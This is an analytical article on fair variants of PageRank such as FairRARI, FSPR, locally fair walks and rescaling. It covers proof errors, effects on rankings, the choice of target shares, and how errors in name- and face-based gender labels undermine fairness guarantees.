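FairRARI accepts any targets that form a convex set, meaning that the average of two acceptable sets of scores is also acceptable. Kariotakis and Konar work out the projection for three kinds of target:

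- **Group totals.** Each of any number of groups receives exactly its target φₖ.
- **Minimum scores.** Chosen members of group k each receive at least αₖ, and only the network's total is fixed, at 1. A single λ then applies to all nodes, and the rule for a chosen node becomes max(αₖ, y[i] − λ). The minimums must not add up to more than 1.
- **Both.** Each group has its own total and its own minimum, so each has its own λ. The minimums in a group must not add up to more than φₖ.

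Suppose the red share in the example must be 0.25 and every blue node must have at least 0.16. The blue leaves then fall no further than 0.16, and the hub falls to 0.43 to make up the difference.

Setting a minimum score for individual nodes addresses a weakness of group totals, which allow one member to hold nearly everything. Kariotakis and Konar connect this minimum to the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. If every member of a group of n₁ nodes has a minimum score of α, the group's share is at least αn₁. Setting α to φ/|R| for all red nodes therefore gives the red group a share of at least φ.

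Rescaling guarantees exact totals for more than two groups with one multiplication per node, and the locally fair walks also extend to several groups. Kariotakis and Konar state, however, that to their knowledge no earlier algorithm could guarantee exact totals for more than two groups.

### A change of restarts in disguise

FairRARI leaves the restart vector unchanged, but its result is often the same as if the vector had been changed. As long as no score reaches zero, the final scores satisfy the ordinary PageRank equation with v[i] − λ/γ in place of v[i], where λ is the amount the projection subtracts from each score in node i's group. For the red group λ is negative, which has the same effect as restarting at red nodes more often.

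In the example with φ = 0.25, this corresponds to restarting at r 64% of the time and at each blue node 12% of the time. FSPR sets a separate restart probability for each node, whereas FairRARI in effect changes these probabilities equally within each group.

This gives FairRARI's scores for two groups from just two PageRank runs, one that restarts only at red nodes and one that restarts uniformly over the blue nodes. The first has a red share of 0.319 and the second 0.128. Mixing their scores with weights of 0.64 and 0.36 gives exactly FairRARI's scores, with a red share of 0.25. With more groups, it takes one run per group.

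The shortcut also shows how FairRARI exceeds FSPR's limit of 0.319. For targets above this limit, the weight on the red run is greater than 1 and the weight on the blue run is negative. In effect, the method removes score that reached blue nodes through links, which no choice of restarts can do. The shortcut is valid until a score would fall below zero, at φ ≈ 0.613 in the example.

### Tests on 22 networks

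Kariotakis and Konar tested FairRARI on 16 networks with two groups and six Twitch networks with four, using γ = 0.15 and uniform restarts. They compared it with FSPR and three of the locally fair methods, and took the lower bound on the change from a single projection.

For most targets, FairRARI's total variation was very close to the bound and far below that of the earlier methods. When the target equalled the original share, FairRARI left the scores unchanged. It also generally preserved the order of the nodes better than the earlier methods did.

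On the networks with four groups, the first group had a target share φ and the other three split the rest equally. This can require very large corrections. In the German Twitch network, the four groups hold 0.58, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.37 of the score. With φ = 0.4, the second and third groups would each have to hold 0.2, so at least 0.35 of the score would have to move. FairRARI still stayed close to this bound, and its total variation was lower than that of the earlier methods on the same network with only two groups.

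These results are strong evidence against the earlier walk-based methods, but the comparison leaves out rescaling. Rescaling reaches the lower bound on total variation exactly, on every network and for every target. It also takes almost no time and never reduces a score to zero. FairRARI is therefore preferable to rescaling only if spreading the correction along links is valuable, which total variation doesn't measure.

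FairRARI took at most 10% longer than ordinary PageRank when the targets were group totals, a far smaller increase than with some of the earlier methods. Kariotakis and Konar note that differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. They wrote FairRARI in Python and ran the earlier methods in C++, so they compared each method only with PageRank in the same language.

The computation stops when the total change in scores between rounds falls below n × 10⁻⁶, the default in the software library NetworkX, where n is the number of nodes. This threshold is strict for the network of 92 political books, but in the largest network, with 168,114 nodes, the scores may still be changing by up to 0.17 per round, out of a total of 1. The running times for large networks therefore probably reflect only a few rounds.

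In the tests of minimum scores, every node in the first group was given a minimum, and FairRARI always met it. The scores were the same as PageRank's whenever the minimum was below the group's lowest PageRank score.

The combined tests are harder to justify as fair. They set a minimum only for the 1% of the first group's members with the most links, and it is high enough that these members together hold at least a quarter of the total score. In the GitHub network, this reserves a quarter of the score for 97 of 37,700 developers. These tests are demanding for the algorithm, but they protect the best-connected members rather than the worst-off.

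### Zero scores

In a test on the political books, the left-leaning books originally hold 0.47 of the total score, and the target is 0.9. A single projection gives 37 of the 49 right-leaning books a score of zero, while FairRARI leaves none of them at zero. Kariotakis and Konar point out that a node with a zero score drops out of any later task that uses the scores.

The restart shortcut may explain why FairRARI does so well here. By the earlier two-group estimates, the red share is about 0.86 for a walk that always restarts at left-leaning books and about 0.13 for one that always restarts at right-leaning books. A target of 0.9 therefore needs a weight of only about 1.05 on the first walk. The right-leaning books lose the score they got from restarts and a little more, but they keep nearly all the score that reaches them through links.

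Whether FairRARI avoids zero scores depends on the network. It is described on its project page as a way to avoid them, yet in the four-node example it gives the blue leaves a score of zero from φ ≈ 0.613, a lower value than with the single projection. The hub receives so much through its links that equal subtractions reduce the leaves to zero first. Setting a minimum score or using rescaling rules out zeros.

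### Is the result optimal?

Kariotakis and Konar claim more than exact totals. They show that PageRank minimises a certain function f, and they state that FairRARI minimises the same function among all scores that meet the targets. For a network of m two-way links, let π[i] be node i's number of links divided by 2m, which is the share of time that a walker without restarts spends there. The function is

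f(x) = ½(1 − γ) Σ (x[i]/π[i] − x[j]/π[j])²/(2m) + ½γ Σ (x[i] − v[i])²/π[i],

where the first sum runs over links and the second over nodes. The first part is small when linked nodes have similar scores relative to their numbers of links, and the second is small when the scores are close to the restart vector.

The statement about PageRank is correct, but the one about FairRARI is not. In the example with φ = 0.25, FairRARI's scores of 0.458 for the hub and 0.146 for each blue leaf give f = 0.04456. Scores of 0.445 and 0.152 also meet the target and give the minimum, f = 0.04390.

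The error is in one step of the proof. FairRARI stops at scores x for which

Σ r[i](z[i] − x[i]) ≥ 0

for all scores z that meet the targets, where r[i] = x[i] − y[i] is what the projection added to node i. A minimum of f requires the same inequality with each term divided by π[i]. The proof argues that dividing by a number no greater than 1 can only make the sum larger. That is true of positive terms, but negative terms become more negative, and the sum can change sign.

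In the example, FairRARI subtracts 0.026 from each blue node in every round, so r is −0.026 for the hub and the blue leaves. Moving 0.01 from the hub to a blue leaf contributes +0.00026 and −0.00026, which add up to zero. The hub has half of the link ends and each leaf has a sixth, so dividing each term by its node's π gives +0.0005 and −0.0016. Their sum is negative, so the move lowers f.

### Does it always converge?

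The proof that FairRARI converges to a single solution also contains an error. It measures the distance between two sets of scores as the square root of the sum of their squared differences. A projection never increases this distance, but the proof wrongly assumes that a step of the walk doesn't either, and so concludes that the factor 1 − γ shrinks the distance in every round.

The proof uses a value of 1 for the spectral norm of P, the largest factor by which P can stretch a vector, but in the four-node example it is √3. A difference of 0.01 at each of the three leaves has length 0.017. One step moves all of it to the hub, where its length is 0.03, and multiplying by 0.8 reduces that only to 0.024. FairRARI still converges in this example because the differences between two sets of scores that both sum to 1 must add up to 0, and these don't.

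Other networks can have several solutions. Suppose six blue nodes all link to one another and each also links to three red leaves. A second copy of this network has the colours swapped, and one of the six central blue nodes links to one of the six central red ones. Let γ = 0.2 and φ = 0.5.

By symmetry, ordinary PageRank already gives the red nodes exactly half of the score, so it is the ideal solution. But FairRARI would also stop at scores that give 85% of the total to the first half of the network and zero to all 18 blue leaves in the other half, or at the mirror image of those scores.

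The algorithm's solution depends on its starting scores. It returns PageRank when it starts from uniform scores. But if the two halves have no link between them, a small shift of score from one half to the other grows by 5% each round, so a slightly unbalanced start leads away from the correct answer. Kariotakis and Konar report no such failures on real networks, and their finding that nothing changes when the target equals the original share suggests the problem is rare in practice.

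### A projection that restores both results

Both proofs hold for networks with two-way links if the projection subtracts λπ[i] from the score of each node i in a group, instead of subtracting the same λ from every node. Here π[i] is proportional to the node's number of links, so a node with three links loses three times as much as a node with one. This gives the nearest scores when distance is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by π[i]. Bisection finds λ as before.

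The rounds now converge to a single solution from any starting point. If we divide each entry of the difference d between two sets of scores by π[i], one step of the walk replaces the value at each node with the average of the old values at its neighbours. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, so the weighted sum of squares can't grow. The factor 1 − γ then shrinks the length of d in every round, and the projection doesn't lengthen it.

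The solution also minimises f. The derivative of f with respect to node i's score is r[i]/π[i]. At the solution, this equals −λ for every node in the group with a positive score, so moving score between those nodes can't lower f. It is at least −λ for nodes with a score of zero, so moving some of the group's score to them can't lower f either.

The table compares the corrections in the four-node example at φ = 0.25, where the red leaf scores 0.25 under every correction. The loss is the squared change divided by its lower bound, and the last column gives the target at which the blue leaves' scores reach zero.

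| Correction | Score of h | Score of each blue leaf | Loss ÷ lower bound | Blue leaves reach zero at φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | 0.430 | 0.160 | 1.06 | only at 1 |
| Single projection | 0.448 | 0.151 | 1.00 | 0.704 |
| FairRARI as published | 0.458 | 0.146 | 1.02 | 0.613 |
| FairRARI, subtracting λπ[i] | 0.445 | 0.152 | 1.00 | 0.731 |

If every node has the same number of links, the two versions of FairRARI are identical and the published theorems hold. The two versions are likely to differ most in networks with a few very popular nodes.

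One-way links are harder to handle because the function f requires the walk to be reversible, meaning the traffic from i to j equals the traffic from j to i. Kariotakis and Konar relax this requirement by including restarts in the traffic, and argue that their two one-way networks come very close to meeting the relaxed version. For the political blogs with γ = 0.15, they report a mean difference of 9 × 10⁻⁷ between traffic in the two directions.

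That number is small only because it is an average over about 1.5 million pairs of blogs. All the traffic adds up to 1, so the average traffic for a pair is about 7 × 10⁻⁷, less than the reported error. The differences add up to about 1.3, out of a largest possible total of 2. The blogs network is therefore far from reversible, and the claim of optimality doesn't apply to it. The Slashdot network is closer to reversible, with a total of about 0.3.

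The rounds converge even without reversibility if the projection subtracts λ times each node's original PageRank score and distance uses those scores as weights instead of π. Each round then multiplies the distance between two sets of scores by at most √(1 − γ), or 0.92 for γ = 0.15. This holds for any network with uniform restarts and requires one ordinary PageRank run beforehand. The rounds converge to a single set of scores with exact group totals, but those scores don't necessarily minimize f.

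## How the rankings change

The corrections described so far change a group's share of the total score, but most people who use PageRank read only the top of a ranked list, where a group's presence can differ widely from its share of the score. Women make up 17% of the 13,015 authors in the dblp network and hold 16% of the ordinary PageRank, yet Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues found no woman among the first 21 names. If gender had no bearing on the order, the chance that the first 21 would all be men would be 0.83²¹, or about 2%.

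A group's total score includes every member, but its presence in the top positions depends only on its few highest scorers. In dblp, women would hold 0.30 of the total score if each had 1.76 times the average score. None would come near the top ten, where scores are probably more than ten times the average.

### Measures of change

Squared distance (the utility loss in the earlier comparisons) and total variation both measure changes in scores, not in rank. If two authors with almost equal scores swap places, both distances stay close to zero.

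Kendall's tau compares two orderings pair by pair. It takes the number of node pairs that appear in the same order in both lists, subtracts the number that appear in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical lists have a tau of 1 and reversed lists a tau of −1. A tau of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs have switched order. Some versions also adjust for ties.

Since every pair counts equally, tau depends very little on the top of a long list. In dblp, only 0.15% of pairs include one of the top ten authors. Tau can also stay high after a drastic change. If women and men were evenly mixed in the original dblp ranking, and a correction put every woman above every man without changing the order within either group, tau would still be about 0.72.

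Two other measures cover only the first k places. Top-k overlap is the fraction of the original top k that remains in the top k after the correction. The protected group's share of the top k is the fraction of those places held by its members. Kariotakis and Konar use a weighted version of this share, which is the protected group's fraction of the combined score of the top x% of nodes.

### The same target in the four-node example

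The table shows the example at a target of 0.25, although FairWalk doesn't aim for one.

| Method | Score of h | Score of r | Score of each blue leaf | Total variation | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PageRank | 0.472 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| FairWalk | 0.472 | 0.239 | 0.144 | 0.063 | 0.0059 |
| Locally fair, neighbourhood version | 0.406 | 0.250 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.0099 |
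| Reweighted links | 0.472 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.074 | 0.0082 |
| Projection | 0.448 | 0.250 | 0.151 | 0.074 | 0.0073 |
| FairRARI | 0.458 | 0.250 | 0.146 | 0.074 | 0.0075 |

All five corrections rank the hub first, r second and the two blue leaves tied for last. In the ordinary ranking, all three leaves are tied. Kendall's tau between the ordinary ranking and the corrected one, adjusted for ties, is therefore 0.77 for every method, including FairWalk, which misses the target.

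Total variation is also the same for the four methods that meet the target. Squared distance differs between them because it depends on which blue nodes lose score. It is largest for the neighbourhood version, where nearly all of the loss falls on the hub, and smallest for projection.

These differences affect the ranking only at higher targets. The red leaf, r, overtakes the hub once the target passes 0.365 under the neighbourhood version, 0.398 under projection and 0.424 under FairRARI. It never overtakes the hub under reweighting, because the hub keeps its score of 0.472 and r can't exceed 0.428. At a target of 0.4, r holds exactly 40% of the score under all four methods, but it ranks first only under the neighbourhood version and projection. The hub ranks first under FairRARI and reweighting.

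### Raising women's share in dblp

If women's share of PageRank in dblp must rise from 0.16 to 0.30, projection adds about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to each woman's score and subtracts about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ from each man's. A woman therefore passes only the men whose original scores exceeded hers by less than the sum of these amounts, 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost exactly the average score in the network.

Such a change has little effect at the top of the list and a very large effect further down. With γ = 0.15 and uniform restarts, every author starts with at least 0.15 times the average score, and after the projection every woman has at least 0.97 times the average. She then ranks above every man whose original score was less than 1.14 times the average. That is probably more than half of the men, because a few popular authors pull the average up. The lowest part of the list would contain no women, while the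 top ten would look much as before.

Rescaling each group's scores multiplies women's scores by 1.875 and men's by 0.833, so a woman ends up above any man whose original score was less than 2.25 times hers. It moves a woman further up the list than projection does if she started with more than about 0.8 of the average score, and less far if she started lower.

If scores in dblp fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the rank, which is only a guess, first place has 57 times the average score and 22nd place has 12 times. The highest-ranked woman would then move from 22nd to about 19th place under projection, and to about 5th under rescaling. Women's share of the total score would be exactly 0.30 under both methods.

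### The published top ten

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues ran FSPR and the neighbourhood version of locally fair PageRank on dblp with a target of 0.3 and listed the ten highest-ranked authors.

| Method | Women's share of the score | Women in the top ten | Their positions | Original top ten still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PageRank | 0.16 | 0 | none | 10 |
| FSPR | 0.30 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
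| Locally fair, neighbourhood version | 0.30 | 5 | 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 4 |

Under FSPR, the first seven names and their order are unchanged. Elke Rundensteiner, a database researcher, rises from 22nd to 8th place, and two men drop out of the top ten. The researchers say the rankings are similar because FSPR also minimises utility loss.

The neighbourhood version keeps only four names from the original top ten. Jennifer Widom rises from 38th to 3rd place, Susan Dumais from 28th to 6th, Mounia Lalmas from 27th to 7th, Elisa Bertino from 25th to 9th and Rundensteiner from 22nd to 10th. These five women are now in the reverse of their original order, so the method did more than move women up as a group. One man, P. Serdyukov, also rises, from 17th to 8th.

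Women hold 10% of the first ten places under FSPR and 50% under the neighbourhood version, although both meet the 30% score target exactly.

### Which nodes each method lifts

The neighbourhood version raises the scores of nodes whose group is in the minority among their neighbours' neighbours. If a fraction q of an author's co-authors are women, each woman receives φ/q times as much from that author as on an ordinary walk. With φ = 0.3, the only woman among 20 co-authors receives 0.3 of the author's outgoing score instead of 0.05. If half of the co-authors are women, each woman receives 0.6 times as much as on an ordinary walk.

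The rule works the same way for men. If only one of an author's ten co-authors is a man, he receives 0.7 of the score that author passes on instead of 0.1, which may explain Serdyukov's rise. The reversal among the five women probably has a similar cause, since women whose co-authors had worked with few other women would gain most. The rule also raised the ranking of books that link left and right in the political books network.

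FSPR favours nodes that receive many links from the protected group, because it restarts more often at nodes whose walks soon reach that group. This probably helped Rundensteiner, who ranks above Widom under FSPR but below her under the neighbourhood version. At high targets, FSPR instead raises the few authors at the edge of the network who receive most of the restarts, and they can then rank above much better-known researchers of either gender.

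Rescaling and the proportional policy for locally fair walks both favour members of the protected group who are already prominent. Projection adds the same amount to each member's score, so the least-linked members gain most relative to their scores. FairRARI also makes equal additions, but these then spread along the links, so members with many links from their own group gain more than the others.

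Reweighting links raises the scores of protected nodes that popular nodes already link to, and lowers the scores of the other nodes those popular nodes link to. A protected node that no popular node links to gains little.

### Comparisons on other networks

Kariotakis and Konar compared node rankings before and after each correction on their 16 two-group networks. FairRARI had the highest Kendall's tau for most targets and networks, well above FSPR and the locally fair methods. Its tau was 1 when the target equalled the original share.

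The experiments also measured the protected group's share of the score within the top x% of nodes. For FairRARI, this share was generally close to the target φ at every x. For the earlier methods, it was often well above or below φ near the top and settled only at much larger x. Every method that meets the target must reach φ at x = 100%, so only smaller values of x can distinguish these methods. In a large network, even a small x covers many nodes. For example, the top 1% of dblp is 130 authors.

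Neither comparison includes rescaling, which would probably be FairRARI's strongest competitor on tau because it keeps the order within each group.

Wang and colleagues computed within-group rank correlations for the MIND news network, and the same correlations are available for the political blogs and Slashdot. The table gives the values for a target of 0.5. The restricted version of AdaptGD uses δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

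| Method | MIND | Blogs | Slashdot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairWalk | 0.819 | 0.590 | 0.121 |
| CrossWalk | 0.812 | 0.513 | 0.120 |
| Locally fair, neighbourhood version | 0.802 | 0.577 | not tested |
| FairGD | 0.970 | 0.562 | 0.218 |
| AdaptGD | 0.814 | 0.451 | 0.223 |
| AdaptGD, restricted | 0.828 | 0.609 | 0.296 |

FairGD preserves the order within groups far better than the other methods on MIND. On the other two networks, books and Twitter, the correlations were close to zero for every method, and Wang and colleagues conclude that none can preserve the original order there.

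That conclusion is hard to accept for Twitter. The group's original share was 0.42 and one of the targets tested was 0.4. Moving 0.02 of the score should not leave the order of 18,470 accounts unrelated to the original one. Ties could be one cause, because accounts that nobody retweets all have the same minimum score, and tiny numerical changes can reorder them at random. A fault in matching the two lists would also produce correlations near zero. The MIND figures are the most credible, because the correlation for FairGD there is almost 1 near the original share and falls as the target moves away from it.

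A correlation within groups also leaves out changes between groups, which matter most for fairness. Rescaling would have a within-group correlation of 1 at every target, even if it moved the whole protected group to the top. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that a service that ranks content by PageRank should mostly adjust how often each group's content appears and leave the order within each group largely alone.

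### How much the solver matters

Two rankings can differ partly because of the software that computes them. In *Fairness-Sensitive PageRank Approximation*, Kumar, Dixit and Saxena (2026) compared the original solver for the FSPR method, which needs a full matrix inverse, with an iterative solver for the same method that uses only the links.

On seven networks of 92 to 18,470 nodes, Kendall's tau between the two solutions ranged from 0.933 to 0.987, so 0.7% to 3.4% of node pairs switched order. The total variation was at most 0.016. In the 13,015-author dblp network, tau was 0.984 and the top 200 differed by two names. (The books network has only 92 nodes, so its reported top-200 overlap of 0.98 must refer to a shorter list.) A gap of a few hundredths between the taus of two fairness methods may therefore be meaningless.

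Kumar and colleagues also propose a much faster approximation, which gives each node a score proportional to its number of incoming links. The score per link differs slightly between the groups. If the protected group makes up a fraction s of the nodes and receives a fraction ℓ of all links, its members' scores are

(1 − γ) + γs/ℓ

times what link counts alone would give them. With s = 0.17, ℓ = 0.16 and γ = 0.15, the factor is 1.009 for women and 0.998 for men. A woman would pass only men with up to 1% more links than she has, so the result is practically a ranking by link count.

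The approximation is meant to give the group its population share s, but the group receives γs + (1 − γ)ℓ, which equals s only if ℓ does. On the six networks tested, the groups missed their targets by between 0.0001 and 0.019. The gaps were small mostly because the protected groups in these networks already had nearly their proportional share of links. The approximation's scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 with those of FSPR. In a network like the political blogs, however, where left-leaning blogs receive few links, the approximation would leave most of the shortfall in place.

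### Rules for the list itself

Other research applies fairness rules directly to the ordered list. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues group these rules by whether they constrain the first k places for various values of k, the order within pairs of items, or the exposure each position brings. They contrast these rules with their own approach, which depends on the PageRank scores as well as the order.

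FA\*IR, an algorithm that Zehlike and colleagues published in 2017, constrains the first k places. It takes a minimum proportion for the protected group and tests the first place, the first two, the first three and so on. At each depth, the number of protected members must not be significantly lower than expected from random draws with that proportion.

If the proportion of women is 0.3, the chance that seven random draws are all men is 0.7⁷, or 8%. This is below the 10% significance level, so the test requires a woman among the first seven names and, by the same calculation, two among the first twelve. FSPR's list narrowly fails because its first woman is 8th, while the neighbourhood version's list passes easily. FA\*IR itself uses a stricter significance level because it runs many tests on each list, so FSPR's list would probably pass as well.

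FA\*IR fills the list from the top, taking the best remaining candidate unless the test requires a protected one, in which case it takes the best remaining protected candidate. Applied to the ordinary dblp ranking at the 10% level, it would move Rundensteiner from 22nd to 7th place and keep nine of the original top ten. It guarantees a minimum number of protected candidates at every depth within the first k places, however far apart the scores are, which no target for the total score can do. It does not control the group's total score or its presence beyond the first k places.

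Fairness of exposure, which Singh and Joachims proposed in 2018, takes into account that people give much more attention to the first places in a ranking than to later ones. A common assumption is that position j receives attention in proportion to 1/log₂(1 + j), so second place gets 63% as much as first place and tenth place gets 29%. Under this assumption, women receive 0% of the attention given to the dblp top ten with ordinary PageRank, 7% with FSPR and 39% with the neighbourhood version.

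The exposure approach can limit each group's share of exposure directly, for example by requiring it to be proportional to the group's size or relevance. A single fixed list often can't meet the requirement exactly, so the method shows different orders to different users and meets it on average.

In the four-node example, the three leaves have equal scores, but a fixed list has to put one of them second and another last. If the order of the leaves is random for each user, each leaf gets 20% of the attention. Each of the five corrections in the table puts r alone in second place, which raises its share of the attention to 25%. This includes FairWalk, even though its red share of the score is only 0.239.

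The right kind of rule depends on how the scores are used. If a classifier takes them as inputs, a score target is the more relevant guarantee, because the order alone is not enough. If a service keeps only the highest-ranked accounts, as Twitter did with its circle of about 500 per user, a rule for the list protects the group more reliably, because an account just below the cut-off is left out however close its score is. A service can also use both, because FA\*IR accepts any scores as input, including those of a fair PageRank.

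## Choosing the target and labelling the groups

Every method for changing a group's share of PageRank needs a group label for each node and a target share, neither of which the links supply. Most methods let the user choose the target, while FairWalk gives every group an equal chance by default. An algorithm can meet its target exactly even if the target is badly chosen or if wrong labels direct PageRank to the wrong people.

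### Does dblp need correcting?

Whether women's 16% of the score in dblp, against 17% of the authors, is a problem depends on the target.

One candidate is the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring and promotion. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. PageRank doesn't select anyone, but the rule can be adapted by comparing the groups' average scores, as the pRule does. A group with population share s then passes if it holds at least 0.8s/(1 − 0.2s) of the total score.

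| Target | Share women need | Change from 0.16 | Average woman's score ÷ average man's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | at least 0.14 | none | at least 0.80 |
| Population share | 0.17 | +0.01 | 1.00 |
| Affirmative share of 20% | 0.20 | +0.04 | 1.22 |
| Affirmative share of 30% | 0.30 | +0.14 | 2.09 |
| Equal shares | 0.50 | +0.34 | 4.88 |

The first standard requires no correction and the second almost none, but under the last, women hold less than a third of the share they should. The political blogs are a clearer case because the left-leaning blogs receive at most 33% of the score, which is less than an equal share, their 48% share of the population, or the 42% that the four-fifths rule requires.

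The dblp network no longer passes the four-fifths rule if "selection" means a place near the top of the list. The first 21 authors are all men, so women's selection rate among them is zero.

The population share also depends on the version of the dataset. Kariotakis and Konar use a later version of the dblp data with 16,501 authors, of whom 26% are women, and women hold 25% of the score. The gap between the two shares is again 0.01, but a target of 0.17 taken from the older version would cut women's share of the score by about a third.

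### What each target assumes

A population-share target assumes that, without unfair influences, the average member of each group would score the same. It needs only a headcount, and it doesn't treat existing links as proof of merit, which is an advantage if biased choices produced those links. But average scores can differ for other reasons. If the women in a field are on average earlier in their careers, they have had less time to collect co-authors, and the target corrects for this exactly as it would for exclusion. The target is also based on the group's current size, so if barriers kept women out of database research, their 17% share partly reflects those barriers.

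An exact target would also take score away from a minority that holds more than its population share, as in the simulated heterophilic networks.

The four-fifths rule avoids this because it sets only a floor. It treats differences of up to a fifth as too small to act on, which suits noisy data and avoids disturbing a ranking for little gain. However, the 80% threshold isn't based on any property of networks, and a service that stops at the floor leaves the group's average score a fifth below the other group's. The rule makes more sense as a way to decide whether to investigate than as a goal.

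Giving each group an equal share of the score assumes that groups matter as groups, however many members they have. Rahman and colleagues chose this standard to counter echo chambers, in which users rarely see anyone from outside their own community. It is reasonable for two sides of a political argument, since the number of books on each side is a poor guide to how much attention each deserves. It is harder to defend when the groups are made up of people. Kariotakis and Konar's network of mathematicians around Paul Erdős has 57 authors labelled as women and 6,870 as men, so equal shares would give the average woman about 120 times the average man's score. The result also depends on how the categories are drawn. With three racial groups, splitting one in two would raise its combined share from a third to a half.

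*Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data*, a survey of fairness methods for networks by Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022), gives 20% as an example of an affirmative target. Setting a target above the group's share of the population assumes that matching that share is not enough, either because past exclusion kept the group small or because its current visibility affects who joins later. The second reason is somewhat convincing where scores drive follow suggestions, because a temporary boost could then lead to lasting links. But we can't tell from the network how large the boost should be, so an argument for 30% in dblp instead of 20% needs outside evidence, such as the proportion of women among new graduates in the field.

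### Where the labels come from

Many platforms don't know which group their users belong to. Saxena and colleagues point out that X, formerly Twitter, doesn't ask for gender when people open an account. All the fairness methods in their survey rely on group membership, so researchers usually infer it.

For the Instagram data, Rahman and colleagues sent users' profile pictures to Face++, a commercial face-analysis service. They kept only users whose most likely label was at least 20 percentage points ahead of the second most likely. This removes uncertain labels but not wrong labels that had a wide margin. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru audited three commercial systems, including Face++, and found gender classification error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

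For dblp, Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues used gender-guesser, a free program that looks up first names in a fixed list. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, describe the list as high-quality and checked by native speakers, but it had only about 45,000 names and nobody had updated it for a decade. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) found that the program recognises Eastern names much less often than Western ones.

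Kariotakis and Konar labelled the Erdős network by giving the authors' names to ChatGPT, which classified only 0.8% of them as women. Santamaría and Mihaljević's test data include a random sample of mathematical authors whose gender researchers had looked up by hand. Of the 349 they could identify, 58 (17%) were women. The Erdős network is older, so its share is probably lower, but a twentyfold difference suggests that ChatGPT missed many women.

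Language models are known to handle names that both men and women use poorly. In *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024), Llama 3 recognised 7% of the gender-neutral names in French records, GPT-3.5 9% and Claude 3 Haiku 14%. Newer models may do better, but some names don't indicate gender. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested several tools on Chinese names. For the most ambiguous names, every tool was right about 51% to 52% of individuals, and even the best possible guess from the name would have been right for only about 55%.

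### Who gets the wrong label

*Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) compared the labels from three commercial services with the self-reported genders of 11,999 marathon runners. The last two columns count names without a label as errors.

| Service | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women | Errors, European runners | Errors, Asian runners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
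| NamSor | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Gender API | 12.1% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 18.6% |
| Genderize.io | 9.4% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 17.3% |

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 people who had published social science articles, a population closer to dblp's. Genderize.io mislabelled 4.6% of them overall, but it was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It mislabelled 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It also mislabelled all 139 non-binary scholars, because its only labels are male and female.

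Telling gender-inference software where a name comes from helps only a little. In *Who Gets Counted?*, telling Genderize.io that the study's 10,000 names were Chinese raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 73.7%, but reduced the share of names it labelled from 79.3% to 50.0%.

### What errors do to an exact share

A method that guarantees a share of φ guarantees it for the labels. Let u be the fraction of the score labelled red that really belongs to red nodes, and w the fraction of the score labelled blue that does. The true red share is then

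φu + (1 − φ)w.

With φ = 0.5, u = 0.8 and w = 0.1, the true share is 0.45. Each increase of 0.1 in φ raises it by only 0.07, and no target can raise it above 0.8.

When the protected group is small, u can be low even if the software is rarely wrong. Suppose 170 of 1,000 authors are women and Genderize.io has the same error rates as it did for the marathon runners. It then labels about 154 of the women correctly, but also labels 53 of the 830 men as women. If errors are unrelated to scores, u is 154/207, or about 0.75, and w is 16/793, or about 0.02. A target of 0.30 then gives women 0.24 of the total score. With the error rates for Chinese authors in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, u is 0.47 and w is 0.09, so more than half of the authors labelled as women are men. The same target then gives women 0.21.

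Labelling errors that are unrelated to scores also shrink the measured gap between the groups. The difference between the average scores of the two labelled groups is u − w times the true difference, and u − w is about 0.73 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. A network can therefore pass a parity check partly because its labels are poor.

The total is easy to correct under rescaling, which keeps the proportions within each labelled group and so leaves u and w unchanged. A true share of τ then requires a target of φ = (τ − w)/(u − w). In the first case, a true share of 0.30 requires a target of 0.39. Someone would have to estimate u and w, for instance by asking a sample of users. The other methods move score around within the groups, which changes u and w as well.

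Even then, the correction doesn't reach the right individuals, because men labelled as women gain and women labelled as men lose. In the four-node example, suppose the software swaps the labels of r and b1. With φ = 0.25, projection meets the target exactly by raising b1 from 0.176 to 0.25, but it lowers r, the only red node, to 0.151.

### Unknown labels

Accepting only the software's more confident labels reduces errors but leaves more people unlabelled. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor's labels with at least 90% confidence, the error rate among labelled names fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about a fifth of the runners had no label.

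Dropping nodes without a group label would also remove their links, which changes the PageRank of the other nodes. Counting them as blue raises w. A more cautious option is to put them in a third group whose target is its original share, so that the correction moves score only between labelled nodes.

Lockhart and colleagues suggest that researchers who need totals use probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. If 77% of people called Leslie are women, each Leslie counts as 0.77 of a woman. For PageRank, the red share becomes Σ q[i] p[i], where q[i] is the probability that node i is red. This sum is still linear in the scores, so FSPR and the projection can use it as their constraint if the target is achievable. If the probabilities are right, the expected red share is exactly φ. But they are right only for the population they came from. For example, Andrea is usually a woman's name in the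 United States and a man's name in Italy.

Wang and colleagues had no labels for the Slashdot network, so they used a program that divides a network into parts with few links between them. These groups are useful for testing an algorithm, but they are based on links, so a fair split of scores between them doesn't show whether the scores are fair by gender or race.

### Several groups and overlapping attributes

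If the targets for two groups add up to 1, no score is left for anyone outside those groups. In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, non-binary scholars were 0.7% of the sample. Setting a target equal to their share of the population is simple once they have labels, but equal targets for three groups would make their average score about 48 times the overall average.

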